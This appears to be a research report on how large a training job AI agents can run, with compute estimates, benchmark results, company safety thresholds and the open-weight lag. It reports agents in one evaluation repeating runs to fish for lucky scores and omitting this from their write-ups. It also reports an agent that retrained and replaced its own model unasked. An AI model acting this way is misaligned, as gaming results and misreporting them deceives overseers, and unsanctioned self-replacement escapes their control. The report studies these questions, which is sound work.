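Even a small part could be far more than agents get in public experiments. Suppose a company has 100,000 research chips about as fast as an H100 and gives its agents 1% of them. The agents would have 24,000 GPU-hours a day, almost eight times what the *Athanor* jobs used in more than four days. At 40% utilisation, a day's computing would be

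24,000 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP.

By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train a 17-billion-parameter model from scratch every day, or to run about 18,000 daily jobs of 1.3 GPU-hours each, the average size in *RSI Arena*. Kavukcuoglu's statement is compatible with either use, so it is good evidence that agents run experiments at Google DeepMind but little evidence of how large the models are.

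OpenAI has published more about how well its agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November 18, looks at how much its staff use agents, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports some of the results:

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% |
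| Research tasks of two to four hours, without human help | 46% |
| Complex coding tasks on inference software | 25% |

Inference software runs a model after training, but reinforcement learning also needs it during training to generate practice answers. An agent that is bad at writing inference software could therefore have trouble setting up a large reinforcement learning job, though it could still launch one with software people had already built.

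Some researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, Udinmwen adds. By comparison, running the four *Athanor* agents for 104 hours cost $1,074. These bills don't show how much computing the agents' training jobs used, but they suggest that companies can afford much more agent work on each problem than most outside researchers can.

Anthropic has published a more concrete example, the experiment in which agents post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. One agent used only about 2,400 training examples.

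The training itself may have been tiny. Suppose that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and that each example had 2,000 tokens. One pass through the data would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 2,400 × 2,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about two GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The real figure could easily be ten times higher and still be trivial for Anthropic. An agent that post-trains a leading company's model isn't necessarily running a big job.

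### Directing a production run

A production run trains a model that the company plans to release. The person in charge chooses the architecture and data, commits a large number of chips, notices when something goes wrong, and decides whether to fix it, restart or carry on. Agents can help with each of these tasks without being in charge of the run.

OpenAI's 79% success rate on training-run checks would be a problem for an agent working alone. If each check had an independent 79% chance of success, the agent would get ten in a row right only 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 9% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, many mistakes would be harmless, and a second agent might catch some of the others. But directing a run also involves more than checking on it. Udinmwen quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

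Google DeepMind's executives describe a similar limit. Kavukcuoglu said that the lab is still far from a full loop, in which a system develops successive generations of models without people, and that Google doesn't intend to give up human supervision completely. Jasjeet Sekhon, the lab's chief strategy officer, said in August that AI companies could already use models to help design some components of other models. As 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, Sekhon compared this to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines, but said that a model able to redesign itself completely was a long way off.

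Anthropic's safety assessments examine whether its models could replace its research staff. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to being able to do so. It later found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and rated the risk from automated AI research as low. A model could fall well short of replacing researchers and still launch thousands of training jobs for them.

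The published statements leave out most of what would settle the question:

- the largest model an agent has trained inside each company, and the most chips it has used for one job
- the share of research computing that agents control
- whether an agent can start a job without a person approving it, and up to what size
- whether any agent-launched job has produced part of a released model

"Human supervision" in Kavukcuoglu's statement could mean that a researcher approves every job, or that a researcher reads a summary the next morning. The difference matters a lot if the worry is that an agent could train a model that nobody has made safe.

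### Tests of training ability

Companies also test whether their models could do this work, though usually on a much smaller scale. In tests reported in its 2025 system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model), Anthropic gave Claude working code for training a small language model using only CPUs and asked it to make the code faster. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in November, Claude Opus 4.5 made it more than 16 times as fast.

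A 16-fold speed-up would be enormous on a real training run, but big companies' training code is already heavily optimised, and the hardest problems there come from coordinating thousands of chips. The test is a good measure of whether a model can find waste in a training program, but the model doesn't have to decide what to train or deal with the failures that come with large clusters. In OpenAI's PostTrainBench-Lite, an agent does choose its own data and method, but only for small models in five-hour runs.

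Unlike the previous two tests, Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires a new idea. It tests whether agents can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

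Money alone probably doesn't explain that result, since each thousand dollars buys nearly 290 H100-hours at the October price. But the result concerns only one invention, perhaps an unusually good one, because people write papers about the ideas that worked. A human researcher's average idea might not reach 15% either. Still, the result suggests that agents with plenty of compute may be much better at running training jobs than at inventing new training methods.

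### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

The first finding in Google DeepMind's October report on AI research is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration". In an interview published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and credited it for quicker releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

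These statements can both be true. Recursive self-improvement here means that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models. The October finding was about whether the whole process had become faster. If research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, AI can do a growing share of the work without the overall pace changing.

Suppose a lab gains 10 points on a capability index one year, all from human work. The next year, people alone would have gained 7 points, but AI's help adds 3. The lab still gains 10 points, so its progress hasn't accelerated. But AI is now a major factor in its gains, because without it the lab's progress would be 30% slower.

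They may also have been talking about different models. The October report was about Gemini 4 Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining recent progress after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about two months.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile for Argon itself. The lab's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and more organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu meant that recursive self-improvement was a major factor for Argon too, it was a much smaller factor in the report's account than in Kavukcuoglu's.

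Both statements were also convenient for Google. If a safety report found acceleration, Google could face new obligations under its own framework. In the press, the same finding helps justify Google's spending on AI data centres and related equipment, which 鲍 puts at about $200 billion this year. Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the "core investment thesis" behind the whole industry's capital spending.

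The October finding has better support, because Google DeepMind compared the pace with an index it had tracked over time. Google hasn't disclosed how much of the recent improvement came from automated research, so outsiders can't check how major a factor it was.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed training compute, staffing data, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

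METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that assistance.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives a slightly different range of about 1.3 to 3 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving faster than at messier work.

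A doubling is much less than the eightfold rise in engineers' output that Anthropic reported. Some of the extra code presumably went into products, and some research has to wait for chips no matter how quickly people write the software. METR's estimate is the better guide to AI's effect on research because it measures improvement in the models, not the amount of code.

It is unclear why METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic while Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own work. Anthropic may use agents more effectively, but the two investigations also used different data and methods, and METR's lowest estimates are close to no acceleration.

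Readers can't examine a majority of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. That motive is reasonable, since information on how agents contribute to training might well help competitors, but it also gives companies a reason to hide the facts that would best show how much training their agents do, especially if the agents are good at it.

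### What the safety frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework, a policy on what the company will do if its models become dangerous in particular ways. AI research is one of the abilities these frameworks cover. The table gives the thresholds for it in the 2025 versions.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | What the company committed to do |
|---|---|---|
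| OpenAI (High) | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Meet a higher security standard |
| OpenAI (Critical) | The model fully automates AI research, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic (lower) | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Strengthen security and make a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals |
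| Anthropic (higher) | A year brings as much progress in effective compute as two average years between 2018 and 2024 | Strengthen security further |
| Google (acceleration) | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and review a written safety case |
| Google (automation) | The model can fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost | Strengthen security further and review a written safety case |

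Effective compute means training compute adjusted for better methods. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In 2025, Google extended its reviews to cover large-scale use of such models inside the company. This matters because an agent can train other models without being released. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research.

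The commitments in the table may no longer apply as written, because the companies revise these policies and Anthropic has since adopted a third version of its own. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did not cross the current policy's threshold for automated AI research.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. Google's two findings in October closely match its two thresholds, one about acceleration and one about automation. AI that only keeps research from slowing down would not count as acceleration, even if it did a third of the work. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled does not by itself show that the company met its 2025 threshold of two years of progress in one, because METR used benchmark scores and a recent baseline, while the threshold used effective compute and the years from 2018 to 2024.

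Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halt development if a model reached the Critical level in either cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, it broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI could do the same with a model that reached that level in AI self-improvement.

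The 2025 thresholds depend on what a model can do or how much it speeds up research, and the commitments mostly cover protecting the weights and justifying the model's use. They don't set a size above which an agent needs a person's permission to start a training job, or require safety post-training for every successor model an agent trains inside the company.

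## Why are agent-run training jobs so much smaller than those of leading companies?

The largest agent-run jobs with published budgets use a few thousand GPU-hours, while a leading company's biggest training run probably uses hundreds of millions. Most of that difference comes from how little computing people give agents. Slow feedback and gaps in the agents' ability would probably matter more with larger budgets, but nobody has published a test of unaided agents on jobs large enough to show this.

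Leading companies don't disclose the compute used to train their models, so the comparison below assumes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a frontier run. This is roughly what outsiders estimated for the largest models of 2025, and may be too low for the best models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V3 is an older but more reliable reference point, because DeepSeek published the model's training GPU-hours in December 2024.

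Three of the other jobs in the table come from recent projects. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives an agent 12 hours on four GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, to design and pretrain a language model without internet access. Meta's research group FAIR and four universities released the Mini-Frontier-Lab benchmark on December 6. In its longest challenge, agents have about 54 hours to train a working chat model from random weights (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab*). *No Second Run* (2026), a report from the research groups SII and Xinxu AI, covers 801-30B, a model that people and agents pretrained together.

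| Job | GPU-hours | FLOP | Parameters | From scratch? | Times smaller than the frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoresearch experiment | 0.08 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 50 million | Yes | 4 billion |
| One PostTrainBench run | 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Up to 4 billion | No | 36 million |
| Singularity-Bench pretraining | 48 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | Agent's choice | Yes | 3 million |
| PreTrainBench | 384 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | About 2 billion | Yes | 900,000 |
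| Mini-Frontier-Lab, full challenge | 432 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.97–2.14 billion | Yes | 800,000 |
| RSI Arena, one agent | Up to 1,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 30 billion | No | 350,000 |
| *Athanor* campaign | 3,086 | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 4 billion | No | 110,000 |
| 801-30B (people and agents) | Hundreds of thousands | 2.1 × 10²³ | 30 billion | Yes | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (people) | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 671 billion | Yes | 150 |
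| Assumed frontier run | 350 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | Undisclosed | Yes | 1 |

*The FLOP figures for the agents' own jobs are upper limits at 40% utilisation, with a GB300 counted as 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The figures for 801-30B and DeepSeek-V3 use 6ND. The Mini-Frontier-Lab row assumes eight GPUs, as in the benchmark's other tasks. The PreTrainBench size is an estimate from its budget.*

Several of the agents' rows cover a whole search, so the individual jobs were smaller still.

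The gap is much narrower for post-training. Two years ago, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported using only about 5,000 GPU-hours for all the post-training of its flagship model, V3. That is less than twice what the *Athanor* agents used. Leading companies have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek's figure is no longer a good guide to how much they use.

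### Money and permission

People set every budget in the table. At the October rental price, the assumed frontier run would cost $1.2 billion and use 100,000 H100s for nearly five months. No company is likely to give an agent that much computing power as an experiment, so the absence of a frontier-sized agent run is very weak evidence that an agent couldn't manage one.

Benchmark designers often have much more computing power than they give to any one agent. Mini-Frontier-Lab ran 464 trials on eight GPUs each, lasting about 3,390 hours in total. That is roughly 27,000 GPU-hours, or $95,000, which could train an 18-billion-parameter model in a single job by the Chinchilla rule. Mini-Frontier-Lab divided the computing power because a benchmark has to compare several agents on many tasks, and a single large run by one agent would provide little evidence for that comparison.

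*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also divided its compute among many small attempts. It tested 20 models on eight research tasks, with six attempts per model at each task and at most 40 H100-hours per attempt. That allows up to 38,400 GPU-hours in total, a hundred times what PreTrainBench gives an agent.

When agents choose a model's size themselves, it mostly reflects how many GPUs they have. Mini-Frontier-Lab's full challenge gives them eight GPUs for 54 hours, which provide at most 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The Chinchilla rule recommends 2.3 billion parameters for that much compute. Five of the seven agents that tried the full challenge produced working models, with between 970 million and 2.14 billion parameters. GPT-6.2 Astra built the best one, with 1.64 billion. Models slightly smaller than the rule recommends make sense here, because the challenge also includes teaching the model to chat.

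A bigger budget wouldn't always lead to a bigger job, though, because agents often don't use all the computing they have. The ten agents in RSI Arena used about 69% of their GPU-hours. On PostTrainBench, which gives each agent a GPU, a base model and ten hours, Lim and colleagues found that only 900 of 1,338 runs started a job that updated a model's weights.

### Slow feedback

Trying many things and keeping what works requires cheap trials, and enough repeats to tell real gains from luck.

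Suppose that repeated runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of σ, and that a new recipe is better by d. If the agent runs each recipe n times and compares the averages, the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To make d at least two standard errors, the agent needs

n ≥ 8(σ/d)²

runs of each recipe. For an improvement half as large as the noise, that means 32 runs of each, or 64 in total. With autoresearch's five-minute jobs, 64 runs take a little over five hours on one H100. With 384-GPU-hour jobs they cost $86,000, and with frontier runs they would cost $77 billion. Noise may be relatively smaller in a large run, but it would have to be very much smaller to make this method affordable.

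Agents are already fairly good at dealing with noise when repeating a run takes little compute. In the speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect gave its agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs tended to rank near the top. In 42 runs, the agent also found that scores varied slightly even when it repeated a recipe with the same seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two recipes more precisely by giving both the same seed. If the noise falls to a quarter, the agent needs only a sixteenth as many runs, or two of each recipe instead of 32.

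That trick still needs several runs. *No Second Run* argues that a full pretraining run breaks the usual research loop because it takes months and most projects can afford only one. A base model's benchmark scores also don't reliably predict how good it will be after post-training, which is what developers care about. An agent could raise those scores by adding fine-tuning data early and leave the model with less room to improve later.

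The 801 team divided the work into smaller loops that agents could complete. They judged checkpoints by giving them a small amount of fine-tuning and testing the results. When something looked wrong during training, agents searched the project's records for a cause. These records covered more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code, 106 settings fields and 1,053 subsets of data, more than anyone on the team could keep in mind.

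One kind of fault was imbalance between experts, in which a mixture-of-experts model sends too many tokens to a few experts and too few to the rest. In the second of two pilot runs, the average imbalance across the network looked normal, but agents scanning individual layers found severe, lasting imbalance in layers 15 and 18. The project traced one load-balancing problem to an infrastructure change that interacted with the optimiser's settings, which neither the infrastructure team nor the training team could have worked out alone. Agents helped make five such diagnoses in about a month.

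The finished model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. It beat Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the model that agents post-trained in RSI Arena, on base-model benchmarks. But the report counts the researchers as part of the system that improves, so this is evidence of what agents can do when helping a team. The average score after one trillion tokens rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run, but the data and the recipe changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the agents' work.

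Those pilots also show that repeating part of a large run is possible, though expensive, which weakens the claim that a team gets only one attempt. The team trained on the first trillion tokens three times, with different recipes, and learned a lot from the comparison. The two pilots used four trillion tokens, a third as many as the main run. A company with enough money can repeat part of a run more often, so slow feedback is also partly due to limited money.

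A company's researchers also get few chances at a full-sized run, so they test ideas on smaller models and judge which results will hold at a larger scale. Slow feedback can explain why an agent's favourite method stops working on large jobs, but unless people are better at learning from a few results, it can't explain why they can still do those jobs and agents supposedly can't.

### Ability

The 1,338 runs that Lim and colleagues studied give the best picture of how agents make decisions during training. The researchers separated an agent's strategy from its execution. A strategy consists of the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages. Execution covers everything else, such as the learning rate, the format of the data and fixing bugs. The distance between an agent's score and the best possible score then splits into two parts:

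total gap = (best possible − best with this strategy) + (best with this strategy − agent's score)

An agent that never changes its strategy can close only the second part of the gap. Most agents started with a default strategy, which depended more on the agent program than on the task. Claude Code began with supervised fine-tuning of every weight in 71.9% of cases, while Codex began with LoRA or a similar parameter-efficient method in 89.5%. Agents later changed strategy only 2.1% of the time.

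A low rate of switching may be reasonable, since trying a new strategy takes time and ten hours isn't long. So Lim and colleagues ran further experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They gave the agent an experiment journal, a library of training skills and a second agent that diagnosed its checkpoints. With this help, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap to Alibaba's own instruct model across three benchmarks, compared with 48.6% when it worked alone. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. In one case, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

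The researchers then copied three runs at a midpoint and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy. The agent scored higher than in the original run on all three benchmarks, by as much as 17.44 points on school arithmetic. When the researchers only asked it to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it decided every time to carry on as before.

This is good evidence that the agent could carry out better strategies than it chose. However, the comparison had only one run per benchmark, and the researchers chose both the new strategy and when to introduce it. It also used a model from early 2026. The newer agents that Zhou and colleagues studied switched training methods on their own but relied on one main source of data. They seem to no longer fixate on one training method, but still have the underlying tendency to stick with one approach.

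*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found something similar outside language models when it gave four agents eight H200s for 12 hours to improve machine learning models on 25 scientific tasks. The agents mostly used the same general engineering tools and rarely tried anything designed for the specific task.

A lack of computing does not seem to be the main reason. In InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training method, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, almost exactly what the *Athanor* jobs used. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it apparently copied earlier work. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

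Both agents used some of their budget to make poor methods look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. With extra computing, a careful agent can repeat runs to average out noise, but a careless or dishonest one can pick out a lucky score, which makes its results less trustworthy.

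The agents had trouble carrying out this particular idea as well as thinking of it. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still didn't match it, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. This is a worse result than Lim and colleagues' findings on ordinary fine-tuning would suggest.

*TasteVal* points the other way. It measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, and leaves the programming to a separate agent that is the same for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A model's score is

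compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a result / model's GPU-hours to reach it

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It reached comparable results with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments, but they had the same programming agent and the same limits on time and computing power.

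Jaffe and Sherburn's result suggests that models can beat experienced researchers when an experiment soon shows whether an idea was good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are simply bad at research. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and no attempt could use more than 40 GPU-hours, so their result doesn't show how models would do with a month-long run.

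Agents do less well when they also have to work out how to measure progress. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 open research problems in which agents get 12 hours with H100s but can't see how their work will be scored. None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average normalised score of 0.523. Poor measurement may account for only part of the shortfall, because the problems are also unusually hard. One is to pretrain a language model without backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks.

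### How can agents match Alibaba and fail at Mini-Frontier-Lab?

Mini-Frontier-Lab covers a much wider range of work than the earlier tests. Of its 29 tasks, six involve pretraining, four continued training and fine-tuning, nine reinforcement learning, five building agents, and five alignment and serving a model to users. For each task, the agent gets eight H100s or H200s for three to 14 hours. Eight combinations of model and agent program tried every task twice.

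Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 3.4%, reaching the experts' standard in two of its 58 trials. Three other models reached it once each, and the remaining four never did. With so few passes, Fable 5.2's pass rate is very uncertain. Even if all 58 trials were independent, two passes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%.

This seems to conflict with the *Athanor* campaign, whose agents produced a model about as good as Alibaba's instruct release. Differences between the tests explain much of the conflict.

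| | Standard to reach | GPU-hours per attempt | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Athanor* | Alibaba's instruct release | 3,086 | About level |
| Mini-Frontier-Lab | An expert reference for each task | 24–112 | 3.4% of trials passed |
| *TasteVal* | The best expert attempt on the same budget | 40 | 2.3 times as efficient |
| InnovationEval | A method from a published paper | 3,000 | 15% of its gain |

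Under pass-or-fail scoring, the result depends heavily on the standard chosen. With the same model, the *Athanor* agents would pass if the standard were Alibaba's instruct release and fail if it were the Thinking release. Their model closed 80% of the gap between the base model and the Thinking release on the visible tasks and 72% on the hidden ones. On Mini-Frontier-Lab, GPT-6.2 Astra closed an average of 43.7% of the gap between the starting point and the experts' standard, and Fable 5.2 closed 40.4%. Faisal doesn't say how long the experts worked to set that standard. If they took weeks, it would be unsurprising that the agents didn't match it in a few hours.

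Time makes nearly as much difference. Ten hours into the *Athanor* campaign, one agent with eight GPUs had a model that scored 49.7, about two-thirds of the way from the base model's score to the instruct release's. The agents needed four days to succeed. Under Mini-Frontier-Lab's limits, the work would have ended at around ten hours and counted as a failure.

The *Athanor* agents also had working starter code and only one kind of job. Mini-Frontier-Lab's agents had to build reinforcement learning systems, serve models and test new architectures, and skill at one of these doesn't guarantee skill at another. One of Fable 5.2's two passes was on a model-merging task, and the *Athanor* agents also did some of their best work on model merging.

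The remaining difference probably reflects ability. The best agents averaged 43.7%, usually falling well short of the standard, on tasks that are closer to a company's daily work than improving a four-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks. Both results make sense if agents are good at improving something measurable through long, repetitive work, but much less reliable at finishing unfamiliar engineering tasks in an afternoon.

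### What limits agents at each size?

Jobs of up to about 500 GPU-hours are small largely because of their budgets. Agents finish pretraining models with one or two billion parameters, which is about as large as the hardware allows, and would probably train somewhat larger ones if they had more GPUs. The agents' ability matters more for the quality of these models than for their size. Every checkpoint from Mini-Frontier-Lab's full challenge scored zero on a test of acting as an agent, but it is hard to blame the agents for this because the budget was small.

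The agents' limited ability becomes a better explanation at around 1,000 to 3,000 GPU-hours. Agents in this range had unused computing time, repeated runs in the hope of a lucky result, or spent thousands of dollars on the last few points of their score. Giving them ten times the budget for the same task might not help much. They could use it to train a larger base model instead, but no published scores show how well this worked in Amazon's attempts at 120 and 550 billion parameters.

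Slow feedback probably becomes the main limit at hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. People stayed in charge of the major decisions in the known projects of about that size or larger, 801-30B and Mirendil-Base. Agents did much of the work in both, and both finished within a few months, so the obstacle seems to be judgement about a few expensive choices rather than the amount of engineering. Lack of money and permission is enough to explain why no agent has done a frontier-size run alone, and there is almost no evidence about whether one could.

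Two fairly cheap experiments would distinguish between these explanations better than another benchmark with a 12-hour limit. The first would limit feedback on a small task. Researchers could give agents and human experts the speedrun with plenty of GPU time, but let each see the results of only five full training runs. If agents fell much further behind people than they do with unlimited results, their trouble with large jobs would come from learning too little from each run. If both groups did worse by the same amount, slow feedback would be a general problem in large-scale research and no special reason to keep agents away from it.

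The other experiment is to give the same agents and a human team 400, 4,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the best model they can at each budget. By the Chinchilla rule, those budgets suit models of roughly 2, 7 and 22 billion parameters. If the agents' models kept pace with the human team's as the budget rose, small budgets would be the main limit on agents. If they fell behind at 40,000 GPU-hours, feedback or ability would be the better explanation, and the speedrun experiment could help show which. One agent's attempts at all three sizes would cost about $155,000 in GPU time, not much more than the maximum that *TasteVal*'s attempts could have cost at the same price per GPU-hour.

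## How capable are the models agents can produce, and does missing safety training matter yet?

An agent could already produce a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones by downloading a strong open-weight model and training it a little more. Almost all of that ability would come from the original developer's training, so the result depends far more on which model the agent downloads than on how well the agent trains it. Missing safety training can already matter when such a model is deployed unchecked. In experiments published in September 2026, an agent doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced the model it was running on without being asked.

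### What comes with the checkpoint

The three main routes to a successor model lead to very different results, and the cheapest route gives the most capable model.

| Route | Example | GPU-hours | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain from scratch | Chai's model with 905 million parameters | About 240 | Solves 34 of 91 fairly easy software tasks |
| Post-train a small base model | The *Athanor* model, with four billion parameters | 3,086 | Roughly matches Alibaba's instruct release of the same size |
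| Fine-tune the best open-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro with a little more training | Perhaps tens | Starts about level with the best public models of early September 2026 |

*The last row is hypothetical, and its GPU-hours are a rough estimate for a small fine-tune.*

Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, provides some evidence on how much the starting model matters. It used reinforcement learning to train models of three sizes in a loop where the model invents tasks, attempts them and learns from the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version with 397 billion parameters scored 86.1 and the one with 35 billion scored 68.5, so the same training didn't make up for a weaker starting model.

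A checkpoint's capability also depends on how it was trained. Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters and scored 43.4 on the same test, 25 points below Ornith's 35-billion-parameter model. At least on this one test, better training raised the score more than making the Ornith model 11 times larger did. Chai's results were similar at a much smaller scale. A 341-million-parameter model trained with the improved recipe solved 23 of the 91 tasks, while a conventional model with 906 million parameters solved 25.

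Further training of a model that is already good usually adds much less. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a company's large-scale reinforcement learning on GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, using office tasks from fields such as finance and law. The training raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 4.1 points. On the company's own tests, the trained model beat Claude Fable 5 and came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5. It cost $0.13 a task, compared with $6.96 for Opus. GLM-5.3 Flash was probably close to those models before this training, so an agent that started from the same checkpoint would be just as close, even if its own training added nothing.

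The *Athanor* agents raised their base models' scores from 15.9 to 67.3, but much of a gain like that comes from bringing out ability the models already had from pretraining.

An agent that tests its checkpoints can keep the model it downloaded if every new version is worse. So a careful agent's final model will be at least roughly as capable as the one it started with, and the agent's skill determines how much better it gets.

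The starting model's ability may also determine whether it can improve itself. *Athanor*'s agents trained a much less capable model, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models tried to edit their own weights. An open model with 27 billion parameters gained 6.6 points, while smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as

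lag = today's date − first date on which a public closed model reached the open model's score

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before December 3. The best closed model by that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

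The three-month figure depends partly on when the lag is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka found lags of roughly two to six months at the release of other major open models, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

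Other measures give broadly similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The software developer Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other general index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

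Agents would have had much worse starting points a few years ago. *Are open models catching up*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers chips and AI, scores old models on a scale where the best result of each era is 100. Llama 2, the leading open model of 2023, gets 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 75.7. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 was at 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

These comparisons cover only publicly available models. As Raschka points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An agent working inside one of those companies may also be able to start from a better checkpoint than anyone outside can download.

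### Which large models have a public base checkpoint?

A base checkpoint has had no safety post-training, so a model trained from one lacks it unless the agent adds it. If the developer publishes only the finished model, the agent starts with whatever safety training the developer did. The largest open-weight models include both kinds of release.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Base checkpoint |
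|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | Published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Published |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 235 billion | Not published |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | 355 billion | Published |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Published |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | Not published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 1.5 trillion | Published |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Unclear |

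The sizes of the last two come from scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), which gives Kimi K3's parameter count and describes the model as almost twice as large as DeepSeek-V4. It is unclear whether Moonshot has published a base checkpoint for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the strongest open-weight model may be available only in post-trained form.

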